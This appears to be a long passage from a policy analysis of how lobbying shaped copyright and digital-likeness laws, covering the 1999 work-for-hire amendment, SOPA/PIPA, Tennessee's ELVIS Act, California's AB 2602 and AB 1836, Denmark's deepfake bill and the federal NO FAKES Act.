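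Peters suggested a narrower rule. Recordings could stay on the list, but "key contributors" such as the featured singer, and perhaps the producer, would keep the right to cancel. Frank Sinatra could then have reclaimed a recording, while a background musician could not. This would have dealt with most of the confusion over co-authors, the public reason for the amendment. The amendment Congress passed also took the right away from the featured singer, which mainly helped the labels. Still, the narrower rule would have been hard to write. Rosen pointed to hip-hop, where a track may be built on a sample of someone else's recording, and Peters admitted that her office had failed to find a simple definition of a featured artist.

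The amendment would have hurt beginners most. As Berman observed at the hearing, a star could insist on a contract without a work-for-hire clause, but an unknown performer could not, and unknown performers most needed the chance to reclaim their rights after 35 years.

Labels and artists also disagreed about how much the amendment changed. Peters thought it applied only to later recordings, in which case it would not have stopped the cancellations due in 2013. Artists' representatives feared that a court might take the word "technical" to mean that recordings had always been eligible, though Peters doubted this. She expected the amendment to matter more in the future, because people were beginning to download single songs. If albums disappeared, it would no longer be possible to argue that each track was part of a collective work.

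### How the artists won

Labels and artists often lobby together, and Greene complained that some people in Congress had come to rely on the RIAA for the artists' point of view. He told the subcommittee that the RIAA had also campaigned in 1999 to make it harder for musicians to declare bankruptcy, because the labels believed some were using bankruptcy to escape their contracts. Rosen said the RIAA had never claimed to represent artists.

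Henley and the singer Sheryl Crow led a new group of 46 musicians and managers, the Artists' Coalition. Billboard ran nearly a dozen cover stories on the amendment, and Sherman called the coverage one-sided. At the hearing, Crow explained that a label advances the cost of making an album and then deducts it from the artist's royalties. She had sold three or four million copies of her first album before she received any money from it.

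The labels had far more money to spend on politics than the artists did. Seagram, which owned the largest record company, Universal, gave politicians more than $1 million in the 2000 election cycle up to July. But the artists were famous, and they had allies in Congress. Conyers and Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, made clear that they would introduce a repeal bill if nobody else did. Berman had at first told artists privately that they would not get a repeal, but by the time of the hearing he accepted that the amendment was not technical.

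The labels also needed the artists' help. That summer the RIAA was suing Napster, a service that let people copy music from each other's computers for free. Henley wrote in Billboard that the RIAA was complaining about copyright infringement after taking away artists' copyrights. A week later the two sides announced that they would ask Congress to repeal the amendment. Cooper told Salon that Napster "certainly didn't hurt our cause."

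Cooper and Sherman negotiated the text, and the House passed it on September 19, 2000, according to the Congressional Record (2000). It became law in October as the *Work Made For Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000*. The repeal took effect from the date of the original amendment and required courts to interpret the law as if neither the amendment nor the repeal had ever existed. The labels could therefore still make their old argument. Hits Daily Double's *Add Conyers* reports that the RIAA continued to maintain that most recordings are works made for hire, so the scope of the right the artists had recovered remained in dispute.

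### What SOPA and PIPA would have required

In 2011 the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association of America backed two online anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Both targeted foreign websites offering pirated films, pirated music or counterfeit goods. American courts have little power over the people who run such sites, so the bills would have applied to the American companies the sites depend on.

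The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against a foreign site and served it on those companies. The order would have required internet providers to stop the site's address from working, search engines to remove links to it, and payment companies and advertising networks to stop doing business with it.

PIPA would have let copyright owners themselves ask a court to cut off a site's payments and advertising. SOPA, as first introduced, would have let them write directly to the payment and advertising companies, which would then have had five days to cut off the site unless its operator objected. This extended notice and takedown from single posts to a website's whole income. SOPA's sponsors dropped the procedure in December 2011 and required a court order instead.

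SOPA also had a safety goal. It increased penalties for selling counterfeit medicines and protected companies that voluntarily cut off websites selling dangerous drugs. A law meant only to protect patients could well have included those clauses, but it would not have needed to give film studios power over a website's income.

Few people in Congress objected at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA unanimously in May 2011, as it would later approve the NO FAKES Act.

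### Who spent what

Three reports on the money and lobbying around SOPA and PIPA measured different things. MapLight's *Sponsors of SOPA Act Pulled In 4 Times as Much in Contributions* totalled campaign donations to SOPA's 32 sponsors from January 2009 to June 2011. ThinkProgress' *CHART* totalled all lobbying spending by organisations during the period when they were lobbying on PIPA. CNNMoney's *SOPA and PIPA attract huge lobbying on both sides* (2012) identified the largest spender on each side.

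| What the figure measures | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to SOPA's sponsors (MapLight) | $1,983,596 from film, music and television | $524,977 from software and internet firms |
| Lobbying on all issues by groups active on PIPA (ThinkProgress) | At least $64 million | At least $12.8 million |
| Largest single lobbyist (CNNMoney) | Comcast, over $5 million | Google, about $4 million |

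Berman was an early co-sponsor of SOPA, and KQED reports that the film industry had given more to him than to anyone else in the House.

The lobbying figures, like Disney's total for 1997, include spending on other business. This is probably true even of the Comcast and Google totals, which CNNMoney describes as spending on this issue. CNNMoney adds that companies need not disclose which side they are on, so the filings don't show what Pepsi or the jeweller Tiffany wanted.

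The counts also differ on whether the internet companies were outspent. In ThinkProgress's totals, supporters spent five times as much as opponents. But Lefkowitz (2012), in *SOPA*, compared the two industries' total political spending and concluded that technology companies had as much money in politics as their rivals but had spent it badly. Both can be right if the technology companies were spending mostly on other issues. They were already increasing their budgets for the anti-piracy bills. Benton's *Shootout at the digital corral* reports that Google, eBay, Yahoo and Facebook were looking for someone to lead a revamped coalition, in a year when the film, music and television industries had already spent more than $91 million on lobbying.

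### The blackout of January 18, 2012

The bills were losing support before the public protest peaked. In mid-January their sponsors offered to drop the provisions for blocking web addresses, and the White House said it would not support a measure that tampered with the internet's address system.

On January 18 the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a black page that helped readers find their representatives in Congress. Reddit and thousands of smaller sites also went dark. Google stayed open but covered its logo with a black rectangle and linked to a petition.

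ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, tracked where members of Congress stood. Before the protest it counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents, and a day later 65 supporters and 101 opponents. Several who changed sides had been sponsors. On January 20 the leaders handling the bills postponed them indefinitely, and neither came to a vote.

### A public revolt or a rival industry?

The best evidence for a public revolt comes from *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013), which mapped the debate using 9,757 online stories about the bills and an earlier version of them, published between September 2010 and January 2012. In a passage quoted in E Pluribus Unum's *Berkman Center maps networked public sphere's role in SOPA/PIPA debate* (2013), the study concludes that small technology news sites, campaign groups and individuals acted as a watchdog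 press, and that traditional media then amplified their work. Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) contrasts this with the view, common in Washington, that Google or Wikipedia had led the campaign. Boing Boing had joined the blackout itself, so it was not neutral.

The study's method works well for finding out who informed the public, but less well for explaining why members of Congress changed their minds, because a meeting between a senator and a Google lobbyist leaves no link for researchers to map.

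Mitchell (2012), in *The secret behind the SOPA defeat*, gives more credit to the technology companies' lobbying. Mitchell thinks the companies were right about the bills but opposed them mainly to protect their own business, and says their lobby deserves as much scrutiny as Hollywood's. The bills would have required search engines and payment companies to police other people's websites, and American Express and Visa were among the companies that lobbied against them.

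But lobbying money cannot explain the timing. Google had been lobbying for months while the bills kept most of their support, and then 70 members of Congress joined the opposition in a day. The protest also partly depended on the companies, because many people first heard of the bills from a Google or Wikipedia page. Wikipedia does not fit the rival-industry explanation well, since it is a charity that sells no advertising and its volunteer editors had voted for the blackout. The activists seem to have made the bills controversial, and the large websites then told people who did not follow copyright law about the controversy.

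This fits Olson's theory better than it may appear to. The blackout page helped readers find their representatives, so contacting them took only a few minutes. The blackout also made the stakes much easier to see, since readers who needed the encyclopedia that day could not use it.

Schuster treats the protest as a rare exception that is unlikely to recur every time Congress considers expanding copyright. To make such protests more common, Schuster looks for ways to organise companies that share the public's interest and to give individuals a reason to act.

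### When rights holders lose

The most obvious similarity between the two defeats is that people could see what they would lose. Henley could name the recordings at stake, and Wikipedia's readers saw a blank page. The losses from the 1998 extension were much harder to notice.

In each defeat, the industry also faced an opponent that was already organised or could organise quickly, and that did not need to be rich. The Artists' Coalition could not match Seagram's donations, but it had famous members and access to the trade press. The restaurant owners who won their exemption from music royalties in 1998 were in a similar position, with a national association that could reach Congress.

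A split among the rights holders made the biggest difference in 2000. The RIAA could not easily present itself as the defender of musicians while musicians were testifying against it. In 1998, songwriters had campaigned alongside the studios. The split over SOPA was much smaller. The main unions for actors and musicians supported the bill, but the Business Software Alliance, whose members also depend on copyright, withdrew its early support, and the domain registrar GoDaddy changed sides after customers threatened to leave. Rights holders can therefore lose without a serious split, although stopping SOPA took opposition from some of the most visited websites in the world, while 46 musicians and managers were enough to get the 1999 amendment repealed.

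Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and a company that opposes rights holders on one bill may support them on another. Google was the largest lobbyist against SOPA and PIPA, but its subsidiary YouTube has endorsed the NO FAKES Act.

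## Likeness legislation in Tennessee, California and Denmark

Since 2024, legislators outside Congress have produced several laws and proposals on AI copies of people's voices and faces. Music companies promoted Tennessee's law, an actors' union sponsored two California laws, and Denmark's culture ministry drafted a proposal. Because a different kind of group was behind the legislation in each place, comparing them is a good way to test whether the sponsor shapes the law.

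### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee has restricted the commercial use of a person's name, photograph and likeness since 1984. The Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 added voice to these protections. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, points out that the Act never mentions artificial intelligence. It applies whether a sound contains a person's "actual voice or a simulation", so both human impersonators and people using computers can violate it.

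The Act also lets victims sue more people. The law firm Phelps Dunbar says that anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public can be liable if they know that person has not agreed. The firm thinks this probably targets social media companies, but a television station that knowingly broadcast an advertisement with a cloned voice could be liable too. Another provision covers tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness. An app that only imitates Drake would fit that description, but a general voice cloner probably would not, although a court could interpret the words more broadly.

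The Act created a new legal risk for television and radio stations but benefited record labels. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *HB2091*, a company can sue over an artist's voice or likeness if it has a contract for that artist's exclusive services as a recording artist, or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. The lawsuit "may be brought by the person or the individual", so the company does not need the artist to join it. The clause covers all the rights in that part of Tennessee law, so a label can sue over a faked photograph as well as a faked song. The clause has no rule for dividing the damages.

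There is a reasonable case for this clause, since a new singer may not be able to afford a lawsuit, while the label has lawyers and may lose sales to the same fake. Liability also depends on whether the individual authorised the use, so the clause does not appear to let a label block a clone its own artist has approved, although the recording contract might. But the clause helps only people with record contracts, so a teacher whose voice someone clones has the same right but no company to pay for enforcing it.

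The right also continues after death. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), heirs who use it within ten years of the death can keep it indefinitely unless they then stop using it for two years. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, warns AI companies that these rights "may last forever in some cases". Copyrights eventually expire, even though Congress lengthened them in 1998. The arrangement mainly benefits the estates of famous singers, which can keep selling the name and voice, since few other families have anything to sell.

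### Who promoted the ELVIS Act

Governor Bill Lee launched the bill in January 2024 alongside performers, songwriters and producers, including the country singer Lainey Wilson. The groups that endorsed it included the RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association, the Recording Academy, the Artist Rights Alliance and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (MusicRow, 2024). It is unclear who wrote the clause for labels. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and it became law in just under three months.

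Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, was among the guests photographed with Lee at the March signing (MusicRow, 2024). As a congressional aide in 1999, he had inserted the work-for-hire amendment that musicians later forced the labels to give up. In Tennessee the artists' groups sided with the labels, and nobody organised a comparable campaign against the label clause.

Supporters described the Act's aim in two ways. MusicRow reported that it protected every person's voice and likeness. The Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* quotes Senate Majority Leader Jack Johnson calling it a law "to protect musicians from AI-generated synthetic media" and another supporter referring to "the future livelihood of an entire industry". The label clause has almost nothing to do with protecting every person, though it has some connection with protecting an industry.

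In November 2025 the estate of Johnny Cash filed the best-known lawsuit under the Act, suing Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville over a song in a national advertising campaign. The case involves neither AI nor a record label. *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Alleged Unauthorized Vocal Imitation* (Curcio, 2025) describes it as one of the first major lawsuits to rely on the Act. The singer was Shawn Barker, a Cash tribute performer, according to a case summary from George Washington University's law school. Cash died in 2003, so the estate could not have sued if the right had automatically ended ten years after death. The case may help settle how close an imitation has to be to violate the Act, but it will not show whether the Act deters people from cloning voices with software.

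### The strike behind California's laws

California's two 2024 laws came out of a dispute between performers and the companies that hire them. In 2023, strikes by screenwriters and by SAG-AFTRA, which represents more than 150,000 actors, shut down much of Hollywood. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, SAG-AFTRA objected to a studio proposal that performers consent to digital replicas at "initial employment". The union feared that studios would scan an actor once and then reuse their face, voice and movements without further pay. An actor starting a first job is in much the same position as the unknown singers in the 1999 dispute, who could not refuse a work-for-hire clause.

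The settlement that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in December 2023 generally required a performer's "clear and conspicuous" consent in a separate document, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" of the replica. But a union contract binds only the companies that agree to it, so the union went to the California legislature. AB 2602 used similar language and extended the protection to commercials, video games and non-union work, as TheWrap's *California Senate Passes AI Protection Bill Endorsed by SAG-AFTRA* reports.

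SAG-AFTRA also sponsored AB 1836, which deals with dead performers. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that proposes the bill and helps get it passed, while a legislator is its author.

### What the studios obtained in AB 2602

Assemblymember Ash Kalra wrote AB 2602 to stop companies from acquiring replica rights through clauses that looked like standard copyright language. One such clause let a company use a performer's actual or simulated voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity".

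The first version, the California Legislature's *AB2602*, also applied to clauses that let a company train generative AI on a performer's voice and likeness. A draft from April 2024, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), would have required companies to tell performers in writing by February 2025 that such a clause was unenforceable. Neither provision became law, and it is unclear whether the studios asked for their removal.

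The studios' influence on other parts of the bill is easier to trace. The Motion Picture Association said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, and called it "an effort to legislate a subject of collective bargaining". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024), the amendments proposed for the April hearing included most of what the association wanted. An earlier draft would have voided clauses that did not clearly define "all of the proposed uses" of a replica, but the amended bill required a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. It also narrowed the definition of a replica from any identifiable computer-generated copy to one that an ordinary person could not readily tell from the original. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to an earlier draft that applied to past work, and Kalra limited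 the bill to new performances from 2025.

The studios had a fair complaint that the state was about to impose another standard when they had just agreed to one after a long strike. The new wording on intended uses came from the union's contract, so the union had little basis for calling it a loophole. Still, requiring a reasonably specific description of those uses gives a studio more room than requiring a complete list.

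The association moved from opposition to neutrality after the amendments, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which negotiates with the union on behalf of advertisers. OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024) also reported at the end of August that the association was neutral. The RIAA supported the bill. The vote was 62 to 0 in the Assembly and 36 to 1 in the Senate (Plural Policy, *AB 2602*, 2024). When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 17, Kalra thanked the association and the RIAA for their feedback (Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra, *Assemblymember Kalra’s AB 2602 to Protect Performers from Digital AI Replicas*, 2024).

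The final text helps explain why the labels found a law for performers acceptable. Under California's *Labor Code section 927*, an exclusivity agreement remains in force even if the replica clause attached to it is unenforceable. Suppose a singer signs an exclusive contract that includes a vague right to clone the singer's voice. The label may lose that right but still be able to stop the singer from licensing a clone to a competitor. The definition of a digital replica also excludes sampling, remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder, which are ordinary business for a label. Legislators seem to have added that exclusion in the bill's last amendment, on August 23, since the Senate committee's summary of the June version does not include it.

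### How much AB 2602 protects performers

A replica clause is unenforceable under AB 2602 only if it meets three conditions. It must let a replica do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, it must lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer must have had neither a lawyer negotiating replica rights nor a union agreement that covers them. This produces four possible results for a clause that replaces an actor's work:

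| | Performer had a lawyer or union agreement | Performer had neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific description** | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| **Vague description** | Enforceable | Unenforceable |

An actor with no representation can therefore sign away a great deal, as long as the contract describes it. Kalra's office wrongly announced that the law ensured performers would have a lawyer or union representative. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the law's wording does not match the common belief that a contract needs both a description and representation. Even the Assembly committee's analysis for legislators stated at one point that specific clauses would fail if the performer had no representative.

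The studios did not create this weakness, because under the February version a clause already failed only if it met every condition. A later exception, which may matter more to them, lets an employer omit the description if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording or performance.

California also has a constitutional rule that resembles a test for capture. A law that substantially interferes with private contracts must have a legitimate public purpose, a requirement meant to keep the state from "providing a benefit to special interests". The Assembly committee expected AB 2602 to meet this requirement easily and quoted the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's observation that virtually all laws do. The rule sets a low bar, as did the Supreme Court's review of the 1998 copyright extension.

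AB 2602 is still hard to explain as capture by the studios. They did not ask for the law and at first opposed it, and it limits what they can put in a contract. But the strike settlement had already committed them to similar terms, so the law added little to their costs, and it held producers outside the union contract to a similar standard. This would have made it easier for the studios to move from opposition to neutrality. The union had its own interest in the law, since employers would have had less reason to hire its members if they could freely replace non-union performers with replicas.

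### AB 1836 and dead performers

A 1984 California law, passed after a court ruling about the actor Bela Lugosi, gave heirs control over the commercial use of a dead celebrity's likeness. It exempted films, books and other creative works. In 1999 Fred Astaire's widow, Robyn, and the Screen Actors Guild sponsored a bill to narrow that exemption, because a federal court had allowed a dance-lesson video to use clips of Astaire. One draft would have required the heirs' consent to digital manipulation of a dead performer's likeness in creative works. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836* (2024) recounts that the studios' trade association called this requirement too broad and wanted more study, and that legislators then removed it. Legislators also extended the heirs' right from 50 to 70 years after death.

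AB 1836 revived the idea 25 years later. Anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, programme or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000. The studios again opposed it, arguing that it would discourage biographical films and that letting heirs sue over a dead person's dignity would break with American law, which has long recognised no claim for defaming the dead. In the Assembly, its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited the bill to highly realistic copies and added exemptions for uses such as news, criticism, parody and portrayals of real people.

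The exemptions applied only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024), the Motion Picture Association complained that this condition made the exemptions almost worthless, because a filmmaker would need to win a constitutional argument before relying on any of them. Bauer-Kahan agreed to delete the phrase and also rewrote the exemption for portrayals to cover documentaries and historical or biographical works with "some degree of fictionalization". Both changes are in the enacted law, the California Legislature's *California AB 1836*.

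For example, a studio could put a realistic copy of the actor Peter Cushing in a film about his life without asking his heirs, provided it did not try to trick audiences into believing he had taken part. It would need consent to have the copy play a new fictional role. Cushing's estate had agreed to his digital copy in *Rogue One*, which played a *Star Wars* villain again 22 years after his death.

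The amendments helped the studios, documentary makers and anyone else who tells stories about real people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had campaigned against longer copyrights, also opposed AB 1836, arguing that it did "not … protect any living person". The studios were still listed as opponents in July, alongside technology trade groups. The Assembly first passed the bill by 59 votes to none and approved the final version by 57 to eight, according to the voting record in Plural Policy's *AB 1836* (2024).

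AB 1836 covers a dead person only if that person's name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it. A family whose dead daughter appears in a cruel video would usually get nothing from the law. The right is also property, which its owner can sell to a company. At the July hearing Jodi Long, a SAG-AFTRA vice president, spoke of the fear of becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet" (SAG-AFTRA). The union also told the Senate committee that living artists had to compete with "digital clones of the deceased", so its members would benefit from the law while still alive.

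Earlier that year, George Carlin's estate had sued a media company over an hour-long comedy special that used AI to imitate the dead comedian. The company settled and agreed to take the special offline and stop using Carlin's voice and likeness. An estate could therefore sometimes get results without AB 1836, but a settlement sets no precedent, and the old exemption for creative works might have defeated the claim in court.

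In April 2024, the Assembly committee mentioned a New York digital replica law alongside Tennessee's. Later that year, Illinois and New York adopted contract rules very similar to AB 2602. In October 2025, California passed another likeness law, SB 683, which SAG-AFTRA welcomed, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

### Denmark's copyright proposal

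On June 26, 2025, Denmark's three governing parties and six opposition parties agreed to amend the country's copyright law. Together they held more than 80 percent of the seats in parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices*. The agreement, which the Danish Ministry of Culture published, would stop people from sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's personal characteristics, such as their face or voice. It would also protect performing artists against imitations of their performances.

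Copyright is an odd place for a right to one's own likeness, because faces and voices are not works. The culture ministry may have chosen copyright law because it is responsible for it, and European copyright statutes already give performers rights in their performances. A paper for the culture committee of the Folketing, Denmark's parliament, justified acting on the grounds that fakes that spread quickly online could become a democratic problem and that performers were likely to suffer badly because almost anyone could now copy them.

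It is unclear how much music and film groups influenced the Danish text. The ministry's concern for performers matches what these groups would want, but that does not prove they asked for the extra protection. The broad agreement among Danish parties is not evidence either way, since Tennessee's legislators were also unanimous.

Denmark notified the European Commission of its draft through a system for checking national technical rules, and the Commission commented on it on February 3, 2026, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that large platforms would block an illegal fake only for users in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see it. Blocking it there might be enough for a Danish pupil whose classmates are all in Denmark, but not for an actor with an international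 audience.

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on October 8, 2026. She cited a video that someone had made from her own profile photograph, in which she appeared to speak, and hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused another politician, Karsten Hønge. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that a central aim is to make platforms remove illegal imitations quickly. Stampe hoped the law would take effect at the turn of the year, but by early December there were no reports that parliament had passed it.

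The bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe admitted the boundary would be hard to draw and said the courts would decide it. In practice, platforms would often have to decide first and could mistakenly remove Danish satirists' lawful posts, as can happen under American notice and takedown.

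### The five tests

| Test | Tennessee: ELVIS Act | California: AB 2602 | California: AB 1836 | Denmark: 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | The governor, with support from labels, publishers and artists' groups | SAG-AFTRA and the state labor federation; studios opposed it, then became neutral | SAG-AFTRA; studios opposed it | The culture ministry, after an agreement among nine parties |
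| Who receives the right? | Everyone, their heirs, and labels with exclusive contracts | Performers and other workers whom a replica would replace | Heirs of people with commercial value, or whoever acquires their rights | Everyone, with extra protection for performers |
| Who bears the cost? | People who spread fakes, broadcasters, platforms, and makers of tools that copy a particular person | Employers who want to use replicas, especially outside the union contract | Film, television and music producers | Platforms, and satirists if platforms remove too much |
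| Does the harm fall? | Unknown; the best-known lawsuit involves a human singer | Unknown | Unknown | Too early to tell |
| Would a law with only the stated aim contain it? | Yes for the voice right; no for the label clause if the aim is to protect everyone | Yes for the limits on contracts; probably not for the protection of exclusivity | Yes for the biography exemption; the limit to commercially valuable people fits only a law for performers | Yes for the general right; the performers' right fits the ministry's second aim |

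Much of the difference between the laws comes from who sponsored them. In Tennessee, the labels' allies got a clause that lets labels sue. In California, the union got limits on contracts, which the studios could only soften. Denmark's ministry began with everyone's likeness. But in each place the organised groups were protecting people in entertainment, and none of the laws does much about a criminal who clones a child's voice to get money from a parent. That criminal is already breaking the law and may be impossible to find, so a new right to sue adds little.

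Removing the clause in Tennessee's ELVIS Act that lets record labels sue on behalf of their artists would leave an ordinary victim no worse off. It might hurt a singer who needs the label's money to sue, but Tennessee could have kept that benefit while requiring labels to get the singer's written consent to each lawsuit and to share any damages with the singer.

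## What the NO FAKES Act says and whom it serves

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas. It includes a clause for record labels similar to the one in Tennessee law and limits on contracts similar to those in California law. Its sponsors circulated a draft in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024, 2025 and May 2026, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Coons and Blackburn then rewrote parts of the latest bill in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), and the Judiciary Committee reported the new version to the full Senate on June 24, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) prints the discarded May text followed by the committee's version, so readers can compare them to see who gained from the changes.

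### A right that people can license but not sell

The bill would give every person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A replica has to be computer-generated, so a human impersonator, like the tribute singer in the Coca-Cola advertisement, would not violate the right.

Nobody could buy the right outright from a living person. The committee also barred creditors from taking it through bankruptcy or a court order, which the May text had not expressly ruled out. But a person could license the right to a company, even exclusively, for up to ten years. The person would have to personally sign a written licence that included a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

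The May text would have let an "authorized representative" sign instead. In *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, the law professor Rothman (2025) had objected to the same wording in the previous year's bill. Young athletes, singers and actors often sign broad management contracts, so a manager could have licensed a replica without the person knowing. The committee removed this option for living adults. A representative could still sign for a child, but a court would have to approve the licence. It could last no more than five years and would end when the child turned 18.

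The federal bill's wording on intended uses is stricter than that of California's AB 2602. The bill would invalidate a vague licence even if the performer had a lawyer, whereas a vague clause is enforceable under AB 2602 in that case.

None of these limits, including the court approval for children, would apply if a union agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the licence. SAG-AFTRA gains because its members' terms would depend on its own bargaining, and studios gain because they could follow one contract. Whether actors gain depends on how well the union bargains, and Rothman expects bargaining to get harder.

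A company could also keep using a replica after the licence expired, provided it followed the licence's terms. Film studios have good reason to want this, since otherwise they could not keep selling a film after ten years. But a label could record many songs in a cloned voice during the ninth year and sell them for decades. Rothman says this makes the ten-year limit much less meaningful. The bill could instead let companies keep selling what they had already released but not release anything new.

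### Up to seventy years after death

The right would pass to a person's heirs for ten years, whether or not the person had ever made money from their voice or face. This is more generous to ordinary families than California's AB 1836, which covers only people whose identity had commercial value. After that, heirs could renew the right every five years by filing a notice with the Copyright Office, but only if someone was using the voice or likeness in commerce with permission. The right would end no later than seventy years after the death.

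A renewal requirement is a sensible way to let unwanted rights lapse, and Congress could have used one in 1998 when it automatically extended existing copyrights. But the committee made the bill's requirement easy to meet. Its text counts a recording or film as active use if it is on sale and the person is readily identifiable in it, so leaving an old album on a streaming service would be enough, along with the notice. This helps the heirs of famous performers, and anyone who buys the right from them, more than the heirs of a teacher, who usually have nothing on sale.

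The committee also let an estate register if the person died at least eight years before the law passes and someone had recently used the person's voice or likeness with permission. Johnny Cash died in 2003, so his estate could hold a federal right until 2073.

Rothman sees no justification for giving people who commercialise the dead so much longer protection than families who want to prevent it. She also warns that the right would count as part of the taxable estate, so a family might have to license a dead relative's voice to pay the tax on it.

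### Why the labels have their own clause

The bill uses the term "right holder" for the individual and for anyone who has acquired the power to authorise replicas by licence, inheritance or other means. Fohrman and Mestel (2026) point out in *The Next Music Asset*, a briefing for the music industry, that owning recordings is not enough to qualify.

A separate clause solves this problem for the labels. As in Tennessee, a company with an exclusive recording contract or distribution licence could sue without the artist's agreement, and a licence for even one work would be enough. The company could also send removal notices and find out who had posted the replica. Film studios, book publishers and sports teams have no equivalent clause.

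A label licensed to authorise replicas of a singer's voice would already be a right holder and could sue without the clause, so the clause matters most to labels that lack such a licence. If Congress deleted it, those labels would have to ask for the singer's consent. Like Tennessee's law, the bill has no rule for dividing the damages.

### Remixes, films and satire

The bill has almost the same exclusion for authorised sampling, remixing and remastering as California's AB 2602. A label could remix an old song without asking the singer, but it would need a licence to make a new song with a clone of the singer's voice.

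The NO FAKES Act would give filmmakers the exclusion for documentaries and biographical works that studios won in California's AB 1836, again only if the film does not falsely suggest that the person portrayed took part.

The exclusion does not cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film, except to the extent that the First Amendment protects it. A studio could put a computer-made Johnny Cash on screen in a film about his life, but it would probably need consent to use a clone of his singing on the soundtrack. The ban on false impressions already deals with deception, so the music exception must have another purpose. It protects whoever controls the rights to the singer's voice and gives producers a reason to license the original recordings from a label.

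The bill also excludes news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit. The May text added protection for non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions.

### AI tools, video games and warning labels

A company that offers an AI tool would be liable only if the tool was designed primarily to copy specifically identified people without permission, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. This would protect companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose tools have many uses. If someone copied a principal's voice with a general voice cloner, the principal would have no claim against the maker.

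In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) claims that anyone in an old photograph could shut down an app that animates photographs. This seems unlikely, because the app's makers did not design it around specifically identified people. A court could disagree if it decided that users identify someone by uploading a picture.

Two of the committee's changes help companies that create artificial people. The May text listed games among the things users upload, but the committee's version excludes anything players generate or customise inside a video game. A game company would therefore be less likely to have the removal duties of a video-sharing site, though it could still be liable if it knew about an unauthorised replica and did nothing.

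The committee also added a defence for purely coincidental resemblance, which applies only if the real person is not publicly known or has no commercial value in their voice or likeness. This is one of the few places where the bill openly favours famous people over everyone else. A practical reason for this is that a studio generating a face for a background character can check it against celebrities but not against everyone alive.

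Telling viewers that a replica is fake or AI-generated would not be a defence under the bill. A clear warning should often prevent deception, but it does not help a singer whose clone competes for listeners, or a pupil whose classmates are sharing a humiliating video they know is fake. The rule therefore fits a law about consent, and it benefits both record labels and ordinary victims.

### Which state laws would survive

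The bill would displace state-law claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", a term it does not define but that presumably includes songs and films. States could keep laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, and any replica law that existed on January 2, 2025. That cut-off is one day after California's two 2024 laws took effect, so the drafters probably chose it to preserve them.

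Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive too. Record labels there could sue under both the state and federal acts, and the federal limit of seventy years after death would not end Tennessee's potentially perpetual right. States would have much less room to pass new, stronger laws for ordinary people.

This compromise satisfies few people outside the coalition. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complains that companies would still have to follow dozens of conflicting state rules. Rothman thinks the cut-off may be unconstitutional because it gives more authority to states that acted quickly. She also finds it unclear whether the Act would preserve older privacy laws that cover replicas without mentioning them.

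### A fake song, from notice to damages

If an anonymous user of a video site uploaded a song in the cloned voice of a singer signed to a major label, the label could send the site a notice without consulting the singer. The notice would need an electronic signature, the singer's name, a link to the song and contact details. The label would also have to state that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies.

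The site would have to remove the song as soon as technically and practically feasible. It would then have to remove later uploads that matched the song's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file to identify copies. The uploader could dispute the removal, but only by giving a name and address and agreeing to face a lawsuit in federal court.

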